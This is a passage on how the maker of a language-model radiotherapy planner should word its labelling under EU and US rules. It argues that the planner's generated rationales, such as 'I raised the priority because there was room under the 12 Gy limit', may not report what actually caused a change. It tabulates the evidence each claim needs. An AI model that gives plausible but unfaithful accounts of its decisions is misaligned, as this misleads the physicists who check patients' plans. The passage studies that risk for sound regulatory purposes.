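All of these entries describe the system, and the company can write them before the first patient arrives. The entry on the explanation feature needs the most care, because Article 13 requires instructions to be correct as well as clear. "The rationale shows why the planner chose each setting" is a factual claim about every plan the planner will make. A company without test results to support that claim could instead write that the rationale is generated text, that nobody has shown that it reports what caused a change, and that the physicist should judge the plan from the dose report.

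Rules on misleading claims also cover what a device displays on its screen and what its brochure says. American law treats a device as misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading. The EU's Medical Device Regulation forbids makers to mislead users by claiming that a device has properties it lacks. Neither rule mentions faithful rationales, but a maker that advertises them is claiming a property for its device. The table lists the evidence a maker might need to support this and other claims. These are inferences from the general rules, not tests that a regulator has published.

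| Claim | Evidence the maker should have |
|---|---|
| "The plan meets every dose goal." | Tests that the displayed figures and limits match those in the planning system |
| "I tightened the left cochlea, as you asked." | Tests with many differently worded requests, including ambiguous ones |
| "No plan can spare the cochlea further." | A solver's proof or a valid bound, not a few failed attempts |
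| "I raised the priority because there was room under the 12 Gy limit." | Repeated runs with that limit changed, over many patients and rounds |
| "Explanations help physicists catch errors." | An experiment in which physicists review correct and faulty plans with and without the rationale |

The claim about the 12 Gy limit is the difficult one because the language model words such claims differently for each patient, so the company can't review them all in advance. It could test the reasons the planner gives most often and block any others, or it could have ordinary software write the text on screen: "Priority changed from 100 to 140. Coverage before the change: 93%. Room under the 12 Gy limit: 2 cc." This text gives the physicist the same facts without claiming what caused the change.

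The company would do better to call the panel "Planner's comments" and keep the word "explanation" for answers that the planning software has computed. A small disclaimer would be a weaker solution, because most physicists will remember the heading "Why I chose this plan" rather than a footnote saying that the reasons may not be the real ones.
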